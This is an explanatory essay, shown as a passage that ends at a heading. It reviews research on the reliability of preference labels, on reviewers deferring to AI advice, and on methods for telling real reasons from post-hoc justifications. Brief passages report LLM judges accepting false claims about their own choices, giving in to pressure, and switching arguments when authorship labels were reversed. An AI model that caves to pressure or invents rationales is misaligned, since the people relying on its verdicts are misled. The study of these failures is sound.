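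In a separate experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses for a small model, and reversing about 33% did the same for a larger one. A common quality check, which counts how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Reversing the closest calls did far more harm than reversing the clearest ones. The experiment shows that this check can miss the effects of wrong labels, but not how many labels are wrong in practice, because Wu chose the error rates. The swap experiment doesn't estimate the real rate either. If 91% of labels were reversed, the reward model would learn to prefer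 the responses people reject.

Some developers use language models as judges instead of human annotators. Wu had fifteen such models, none of them among today's leading ones, pick a response and explain why, and then calmly told them that they had picked the other. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Most of the models could check what they had picked, because their first answers were still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only the choice and no reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Pressure was more effective than misinformation, with a median rate of giving in of 91% when Wu correctly reminded thirteen models of their choice but urged them to reconsider.

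### Is there a preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators' responses may not reflect a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people who answered the same political question at different times gave close to random answers. People tend to give an opinion when asked, even if they didn't have one before. Annotators may also form a preference on the spot based on whatever seems important at that moment, or understand a word such as "helpful" differently from one another.

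Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such responses in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no real preference behind them. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

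These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by their view of whether anyone could have a preference about such content. A simpler explanation is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with the content and wording of the prompt. Carelessness is therefore an incomplete explanation, but it probably accounts for some cases, such as the person who gave 91 to a response that only repeated the user's message.

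In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from this data reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix shows a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew panels of five from the more consistent half of the raters and compared the majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict reversed on 17 prompts, or about 11%. When they drew panels from the less consistent half instead, it reversed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

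Even the 11% is hard to interpret, because nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts about one kind of harm, such as threats to privacy, with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied. But Li and colleagues had deliberately produced prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who considers one privacy request innocent and another dangerous may have stable views and still look inconsistent by this measure.

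The more consistent raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters therefore removes many of the more lenient ones, which could change some verdicts from harmless to harmful even if every rater's opinions were settled. Li and colleagues had favoured borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that inconsistency, as they measure it, is not random noise that averages out. They leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

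Asking people the same question again is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 pairs (68%). They did so in 74% of pairs where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

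A rate of 68% is compatible with real preferences. Suppose an annotator has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability *p* each time. Ignoring ties, she makes the same choice twice with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. She would then be unreliable on any single pair but informative over many, and the reward model's formula already allows for choices that are only probable. However, the same 68% would result if she had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. In that case most of her labels would contain no information about what she wants. One repeat of each pair cannot separate these possibilities, though the higher rate for strong preferences suggests that annotators have some idea which of their choices are firm.

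People change their answers less often on some questions with higher stakes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people in several sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When a case came up again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

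### An unstable preference or a false rationale?

Collecting annotators' reasons helps only if the reasons are true, and a stable preference does not show that they are. An annotator might always pick the longer response because of its length, but always write that she chose it for its accuracy. Reasons can also be true when the preference is unstable. Another annotator might pick the detailed response in a pair on Monday because it is thorough, then pick the short one on Thursday because it is clear.

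Showing the same pair again, with the earlier choice hidden, would reveal the colleague's change of mind but not the first annotator's false rationale. Detecting the false rationale would require applying the counterfactual test to the feature she cites, for instance by putting a factual error into the longer response without changing its length. If she reads it properly and still picks it, accuracy probably didn't decide her choice.

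When preferences are unstable, one changed choice proves little, because the annotator might have changed it anyway. In the three-day retest, people did not repeat their choice for 32% of unedited pairs. If researchers added errors to responses an annotator had called accurate, and she then changed her choice in 35% of pairs, the errors would have made little difference. A rate of 80% would clearly show that accuracy had been one of the actual reasons for her choices. Wu's experiment included neither repeated nor edited pairs, so it cannot show how many participants would have made the same choice again, or how many of the reasons they gave for their real choices were true.

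## When the AI's answer comes first, how much of the thinking is the reviewer's?

The annotators in Wu's experiment chose between two responses without any hint about which was better. But the caseworker at the benefits office may see the AI's recommendation before she opens the file, and it can affect her verdict in several ways.

A reviewer can treat the AI's advice as evidence. If the system is usually right, its advice that a claim is bad makes that more likely, and she can weigh the advice together with what she finds in the file. The advice can also act as an anchor, pulling her judgement towards it whether or not it is informative. If the AI puts an overpayment at $5,000, she may settle on $4,000 after reading the file, although she would have said $2,000 without seeing a figure.

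Or she may accept the AI's recommendation without adequately checking it against other evidence, which is called *automation bias*. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits the idea to a 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Finally, if the recommendation comes with reasons, they may persuade her, or she may copy them onto the form after deciding for some other reason.

### When it makes sense to defer

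Suppose the caseworker would be right about 75% of claims on her own and the AI is right about 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. Each claim has only two possible outcomes, so they disagree when exactly one of them is right:

P(AI right, caseworker wrong) = 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225

P(AI wrong, caseworker right) = 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 30% of claims, and the AI is right in 0.225 / 0.30 = 75% of those disagreements. If she knows these figures and has no special reason to trust herself on a particular claim, she should go with the AI. In 100 claims, if she stuck to her own view, she would correct seven or eight of the AI's ten mistakes but overturn 22 or 23 of its 90 correct recommendations.

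A reviewer can follow many wrong recommendations without reviewing badly. Someone who always defers to the AI follows every wrong recommendation but still gets 90 claims right, while someone who never defers agrees with only a quarter of the wrong recommendations but gets 75 claims right.

But a caseworker who always defers to the AI adds nothing, like a Nevada referee who signs every ruling. To add something, she must be able to tell when she is likely to do better than the AI. Suppose she feels sure about 40% of files and is right on 95% of those but only about 62% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is still 75%. If the AI is right on 90% of both kinds of file and she overrules it only when she feels sure, 92% of the verdicts will be right.

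The reviewer's mistakes and the AI's may not be independent, especially if she reads the AI's summary instead of the file. In the extreme case, she is wrong about every claim the AI gets wrong. Any disagreement is then her error, so she should always defer to the AI, and her review can't catch any of its mistakes.

She can therefore have a good reason to defer, and she could state it truthfully: "The system is right more often than I am, and I found nothing in the file that it seems to have missed." If she instead writes that she denied the claim because the contract allowed shift changes, her account of how she decided is false even if the verdict is sensible, since she relied on her trust in the AI rather than on the merits of the case.

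### A wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a marking task in which they had little reason to defer. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a checklist stating which were correct, and a previous grader's mark of 5 out of 10. Teachers could therefore work out the fair mark by counting. For some, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an algorithm. Teachers then gave their own mark.

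| Previous mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% (0.30 points) larger after adjusting for the teachers' subject and county. Without that adjustment, it was about 14% (0.20 points) larger.

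When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both cases together, they found that the label's effect did differ between them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports no such asymmetry in a simulated medical task, where people were about as willing to follow an AI that gave false alarms as one that missed cases. Those participants were not medical experts and may not have cared which kind of error they made.

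The similarity between the two groups matters more than the effect of the label. The previous mark was three points from the fair mark, and when teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh 5, their own marks were still about 1.4 points off on average. This could be anchoring, but no group marked the work without seeing a previous mark, so the experiment can't measure how strong the anchor was. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for being strict or generous.

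Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates the result by presenting it as a general preference for AI. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both cases. They were also mildly unwilling to let AI grade students, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5.

These ratings make the researchers' explanation puzzling. They estimate that teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability accounts for 73% of the effect for harsh marks, and its perceived responsibility for 47%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate parts of the effect. Teachers also rated the grader only after giving their own mark. A teacher who had let a 5 stand might then rate the grader as able because that made the decision look sensible. The rating would be a post-hoc justification, although the researchers treat it as a possible cause.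 They do call this part of their evidence suggestive.

Goulas and colleagues didn't ask the teachers to explain their marks. In a follow-up registered as *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali plan to ask teachers how they made their decisions.

### How often do people follow wrong answers?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants solved seven puzzles, and most could consult a chatbot on the same page. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

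The three experiments had 1,372 participants. In the first, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had access to the chatbot and solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot was set to be wrong more often.

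Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Press reports differ on how often people accept wrong AI answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives 80%, while an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2%. Both figures are in the study, but they cover different sets of puzzles.

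| Wrong answers followed | Out of |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | Puzzles in the first experiment on which the chatbot was set to be wrong and the participant consulted it |
| 73.2% | The same kind of puzzles in all three experiments |
| 57.9% | The same kind of puzzles, when participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether they were right |
| About 42% | All puzzles in the first experiment on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those on which the participant never consulted it |

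Participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of these puzzles, so the 79.8% rate when they used it works out to about 42% of all the puzzles (0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42). Shaw made the same qualification in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, describing the 80% as "conditional on chat use".

Many of those who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants followed its answer about 42% of the time, and access to it reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If its wrong answers never helped anyone find the right one, about a third of the wrong answers that participants followed replaced a right answer (14.3 / 42). In the other two-thirds, the person would have been wrong without the chatbot.

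This also makes it harder to tell who surrendered. Someone might think the ball costs ten cents, ask the chatbot to check, and get the same answer with an explanation. Shaw and Nave would count that as surrender, but the person had reached the answer before the chatbot appeared to confirm it.

Trusting the chatbot was not obviously foolish either, since people could reasonably expect it to be good at short puzzles and nobody had told them it would give wrong answers on purpose. Even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those working alone. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

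Payment and feedback together made people more selective about following the chatbot. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. The researchers introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which made people more careful.

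Valerio Capraro and colleagues ran a more extreme test, described in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with access to AI, and confidence rose.

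Capraro notes that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. In these experiments they seemed to adopt the AI's answer outright, which looks more like replacing their judgement than anchoring it. But someone who can't remember a uniform has little judgement to replace. A caseworker who reads the contract in front of her is better able to form her own.

### Advice that comes with reasons

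In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 real entries to a health innovation competition. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure. Of the participants, 72 were connected with the competition's organiser, MIT Solve, and 156 were students and recent graduates. They worked with a timer set to two and a half minutes per entry. They judged some entries without AI advice, some with a recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale (which the researchers call a narrative). Each person worked under two of these three conditions.

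Without seeing any advice, people agreed with the AI's recommendation 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the recommendation and to 75% when they also saw the narrative. The narrative made little difference overall, but it mattered for one kind of rejection.

| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries rejected when the AI advised rejection on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed | 59% | 82% | 79% |
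| Entries rejected when the AI advised rejection on matters of judgement, such as overall quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

People can check for themselves whether an entry has a prototype. It is harder to judge whether the entry is good enough to deserve an expert's time, and on that question a written argument persuaded more people to reject the entry.

Lane and colleagues describe the narrative as plausible text that GPT-4 produced from patterns in its training data. It is not a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. A screener who adopts it as a rationale may therefore be repeating reasons that produced neither the screener's decision nor the AI's recommendation.

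The versions of the study differ on whether the narrative made decisions worse. According to the 2025 abstract, people chose better with either form of AI advice than with none, and the narrative brought no further improvement. In the earlier version, only people who saw the recommendation without a narrative chose better than those without advice. Two later summaries are closer to the earlier version. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the narrative removed the benefit of the advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the narrative led people to reject more entries that an expert panel would have passed. The versions may differ partly because of how they measure quality. All four accounts are consistent with the recommendation helping on its own and the narrative bringing no further improvement.

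More active reading didn't always mean more independent thinking. When the AI gave a narrative for rejecting an entry on factual grounds, reviewers who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it. They may have checked the AI's claims and found them wrong. But Lane and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers may also have disagreed from the start and looked for material to justify passing the entry.

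Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether an AI's reasoning persuades people even when they have important information that the AI lacks. They recruited 752 people online to predict whether job candidates should be hired, and paid them for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

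Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation and made a final decision afterwards. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning. When they had the extra rating, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, compared with 81.3% for those who saw the short reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw the long one. So *judgement-first review*, in which the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's, did not stop the AI's reasoning from affecting final decisions.

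All three groups used the information the AI lacked, agreeing with it less and becoming more accurate. But accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge, which probably explains some of the gap. However, they also found that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when trusting the AI was a good idea, and so left less room for improvement on the next 20.

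Explanations can also do more good than harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. If both differences are real, explanations increase the number of correct verdicts when the AI is right more than about a third of the time.

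All three experiments suggest that reasons tend to make people agree with an AI more, whether or not it is right. This improves the average verdict when the AI is very accurate, but it does not help the caseworker catch the AI's mistakes.

### People who trust themselves too much

People can also give an AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants classified statements as true or false. They could see the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. These estimates were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements given a 90% chance of being true were true. When the AI was very confident, participants would have been right more often if they had copied it.

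Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants weighted the AI's predictions roughly correctly but gave too much weight to what they knew or had found out themselves.

For example, suppose Ana thinks a statement is false, and that her own information is right 60% of the time in such cases. The AI puts the chance that it is true at 90%. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the odds that it is true are

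(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 6,

which is a probability of about 86%. If she wrongly believes that her own information is right 95% of the time, she calculates

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 0.47,

or about 32%, and rejects the AI's answer. She has correctly judged how reliable the AI is, but not how reliable she is.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, as automation bias predicts, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information. A person can therefore check less because of the AI and still put too much trust in the results of their own checks.

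Agarwal and colleagues got the best results when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, adding people would barely improve accuracy over the AI alone.

These results are compatible with Shaw and Nave's. The fact-checkers all saw the AI's estimate, including those who already felt sure of their answer. The puzzle-solvers chose when to ask, and probably asked more often when they were unsure. They didn't consult the chatbot on nearly 46% of the puzzles for which it was set to be right, although some of them presumably knew the answer already. Counting only the wrong answers people follow would miss the mistakes they make by not asking.

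### Whose reasons are on the form?

These experiments are good evidence that AI advice changes verdicts, but they recorded very little about reviewers' reasons. The teachers gave a mark and rated the previous grader, and the puzzle-solvers gave answers and rated their confidence. Shaw and Nave predicted that people who surrender would give shorter justifications, but they didn't collect any. Chen and colleagues analysed hiring decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues analysed judgements about whether statements were true. Lane and colleagues came closest to recording reasons, because screeners who rejected an entry had to select the criterion it failed. But a tick beside "quality" doesn't show whether the screener found the entry weak or was persuaded by the AI's account of its weaknesses.

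So these studies don't show how often reviewers present an AI's reasons as their own. But whenever the AI's advice affected the verdict, a rationale that discusses only the merits of the case leaves out part of the explanation. For example, a teacher could justify a 6 by pointing to the student's wrong answer without mentioning that an algorithm had suggested a 5. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* asks a similar question about AI systems that must give reasons in a set format, namely whether the content "describes the decision or decorates it".

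Reasons that come from an AI can still become the reviewer's own. Suppose the caseworker leans towards granting a claim, and the AI's summary points her to the clause on shift changes. She reads the contract, sees that the clause allows the change, and denies the claim because of it. Her rationale is true, even though she might never have found the clause herself. Something similar may have happened to some screeners, since more of them rejected entries when they saw the narrative. If a point in the narrative changed a screener's mind, it was an operative reason for the verdict, whether or not it was a good one.

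If the reviewer would have followed the AI's recommendation anyway, and took the clause from the summary only to fill in the form, the reason she gave is a post-hoc justification. The AI also made confabulation easier by supplying a plausible reason when she needed one.

Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had affected the rating. They skipped the explanation more often when their bonus depended on repayment. A loan officer who skips it could sincerely write that the applicant was a poor risk without knowing whether the AI's rating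 depended on race.

A supervisor who takes such rationales at face value will be too confident in the verdicts. If the caseworker and the AI judge independently, the accuracy figures from earlier imply that both are right on 67.5% of claims and both are wrong on 2.5%, so when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. If she agrees only because she trusts the AI, their shared verdict is right 90% of the time, which is the AI's own accuracy. A supervisor who reads a rationale about the contract has reason to think that two separate judgements support the denial, when there may have been only one.

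## How can reasoning be told apart from justification?

A supervisor who doubts a reviewer's rationale about the contract can test it by changing something, such as a label on the screen or a fact in the file, and seeing whether the verdict and the reasons change too. She will learn little from rereading the rationale. Four of the five main tests work by making such changes, and the fifth looks for patterns in verdicts that reviewers have already given.

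### Does a label change the verdict?

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether an "AI-approved" label sways its reviewers. It gives the same draft decision to 200 of them, shows the label to a random 100, and asks everyone for a verdict and reasons. Of the 100 who see the label, 60 accept the draft, compared with 40 of the 100 who don't. Because the label was assigned at random, the office can attribute the difference to the label, within a margin of error.

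If the label never makes anyone less likely to accept, 40 of those 60 would have accepted anyway and the label moved the other 20. Suppose 3 of the 60 mention the label in their rationale. Then the number it moved who didn't say so is at least

60 − 40 − 3 = 17.

The number could be as high as 20, because the three who mentioned the label may have accepted for other reasons. If the label also deterred some people from accepting, 17 is still a minimum. For example, if it deterred 5 people, it must have led 25 others to accept to leave a net gain of 20.

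The office can't tell which of the 57 reviewers who accepted without mentioning the label were swayed by it, because each saw the file only once, with the label. Between 37 and 40 of them would have accepted without seeing it, so a supervisor who accused one at random of being swayed would probably be wrong. The office could instead randomise the label across one caseworker's files. If she accepted 60 of 100 labelled files and 40 of 100 similar unlabelled ones, the office would have evidence that the label sways her, but it still wouldn't know on which files.

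Estimating these numbers precisely also requires large groups. With 100 reviewers in each, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 14 points, so the true difference could be as small as 6 and the silent group as small as 3. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 4 points. Detecting an effect takes fewer people than estimating its size. The office needs about 100 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, but about 1,500 for a rise from 40% to 45%.

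The test can't distinguish reviewers who hide an influence from those who are unaware of it. Experiments on jury selection have the same problem. American lawyers may dismiss some prospective jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, had people choose which of two prospective jurors to dismiss, and varied the jurors' race. Race affected the choices, but participants rarely cited it, according to the law article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*. Instead, 96% said their main reason was either that one juror knew about police misconduct or that the other distrusted statistics. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race, but some participants may not have noticed it.

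### Who wrote this passage?

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how people respond to labels on AI writing. Each of the 556 participants compared five pairs of passages. The passages all retold the same story, about an argument on a bus, in styles such as Cockney or science fiction. In each pair, one passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants chose the passage that better matched the style.

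| Labels on the two passages | Share of choices for GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

Reversing the labels raised the share by 13.7 percentage points, so the labels decided at least about 14 in 100 choices. Participants didn't give reasons, so nobody can calculate how many would have not mentioned the label. The labels also named Queneau and GPT-4, so some people may have favoured a published author over a chatbot, rather than humans over AI. Haverals and Martin got similar results with plainer labels, but only when AI models were the judges.

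The label may also have worked in the opposite direction in some styles. One exercise had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's passage broke the rule nine times. When the passage was correctly labeled, 12 of 31 people chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. A difference that size among 64 people could easily be chance, especially in one of 30 styles. If the difference is real, the 13.7 points understate how many choices the labels affected.

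Fourteen AI models judged the same passages with correct and reversed labels and gave reasons after choosing, which produced 5,846 pairs of rationales. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. When it did, at least one argument switched sides in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when the choice stayed the same. For example, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's Cockney passage as "standard English with occasional slang" when the labels were correct, but called it "more natural and less forced" when they were reversed. Haverals and Martin treat these rationales as post-hoc accounts. The rationales come from models, so they are not evidence of how people would explain the same choices.

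Adding a placebo control would help an office interpret its own results. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests AI judges with hidden, correct and reversed labels, and with a placebo, a credible badge that contains no information about the text. If the placebo raised acceptance as much as "AI-approved" did, reviewers would be responding to official-looking badges in general and not to the AI's opinion.

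### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Besides leaving out influences on their verdicts, reviewers can cite considerations that had little effect. An office can find such considerations by comparing the weights a reviewer reports with those in a model fitted to her verdicts on many files, as researchers did with stockbrokers and magistrates.

Evans, Harries and colleagues studied 35 family doctors around Plymouth in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*. Each doctor read about 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues, and marked how likely they were to prescribe a drug that lowers blood fats. Afterwards the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced their decisions.

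| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it measurably did (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know these risk factors matter but can't weigh so many at once. A caseworker who lists five grounds for a denial may similarly have relied on only one or two.

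The method can miss small effects, though. If the 13 cues explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a cue would need a weight of about 0.13, out of a maximum of 1, for the model to detect it reliably enough to count. The average weight for family history was 0.06. Some of the doctors who said they used family history may have been right, but used it too little for the method to detect with 130 patients.

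Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that a mismatch can also come from the wrong kind of model or a poor way of asking. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) considered whether doctors seemed to overrate cues only because the model simply added up the cues' effects, and rejected that explanation. She found that the doctors' stated weights resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. If reviewers do the same, a caseworker who opened the contract may sincerely cite it even though it didn't affect her decision.

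Real past verdicts are harder to analyse than verdicts on imaginary patients. If the AI usually advises denial when a contract allows shift changes, a caseworker who follows the AI will appear to care about the contract. The model must include the AI's advice as a cue, and the office needs enough files where the advice and the contract favour different verdicts. Even then, the fitted weights describe her usual practice and can't establish why she denied a particular claim.

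### The same file twice

An office can also give a reviewer the same case again after a delay, with the names changed and her earlier verdict hidden, and then compare the two verdicts and the reasons she gave for them. Such checks are rare in data annotation. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research reported one.

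In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each survey came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper, rewritten in the same format, and appeared in both surveys. The researchers were not told that it was repeated.

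Scores for this repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the rise could be due to chance. The stronger finding is that individuals were inconsistent. The ratings had a reliability of 0.59, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the two occasions. Zhang and colleagues estimated the typical error in a single rating at 1.585 points. Since two ratings contain two such errors, the smallest change in one person's score that they could confidently call real was

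1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

A scientist who gave the idea an 8 in the first survey and a 4 in the second could therefore have held the same opinion throughout.

The scientists also scored each idea on eight qualities, which are close to reasons for the overall rating. Some of these scores were even less stable. Agreement between the two surveys was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. The weight the scientists as a group put on each quality didn't change significantly, though individuals' weights may have changed in ways that cancelled out.

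Zhang and colleagues found that the scientists' stated priorities, combined with each scientist's own scores for the eight qualities, predicted their overall ratings. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it sounds, because a scientist who likes an idea may score it highly on every quality, and then almost any set of priorities would predict a high overall rating.

A changed verdict may be noise, or the reviewer may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning a new rule. Rehren (2020) found that reconsidering in light of reasons couldn't easily explain why people's moral judgements changed between sessions. Showing the reviewer the file a third time would help more than asking why she changed her verdict, because her answer would be another rationale of uncertain accuracy. If she changed her mind, the third verdict should usually match the second, but if the change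 was noise, the third is no more likely to match the second than the first.

A stable verdict doesn't prove that the stated reason for it is true either. An annotator might always pick the longer response but say they chose it for its accuracy. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged some pairs of AI responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and their scores never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. But *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) points out that a consistent bias also produces consistent answers.

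A change in a reviewer's reasons is more informative when the verdict stays the same. If the caseworker cites the contract in March and then, in April, cites the missing request for another shift, she may have had both reasons each time and mentioned only one. But if she treats the missing request as decisive in one denial and irrelevant in the next, at least one of those accounts is probably wrong, unless she changed her mind about the rule.

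### Swapping the recorded verdict

In a swap test, the office waits until a caseworker has granted a claim, then shows her a denial as if it were her decision and asks her to explain it. The office counts how often caseworkers object. If a caseworker defends the denial, her explanation can't be the reason she granted the claim, so the test shows that she can write a plausible rationale for a decision she didn't make.

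As in the choice-blindness experiments, this result does not prove that the reviewer's ordinary rationales are false, and she may have noticed that a verdict had been changed and said nothing. The office should therefore ask her afterwards whether anything seemed wrong, then show her a list of files and ask which verdicts it had changed.

A few swaps are also weak evidence about any one person. A caseworker who objects to half of all swaps has a 1 in 16 chance of missing four in a row. Objecting doesn't prove careful reasoning either, because someone who denied a claim on a hunch may remember the denial and protest when the screen shows "granted". The test is better suited to checking whether written rationales would expose errors in an office's records.

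### Changing the fact in the rationale

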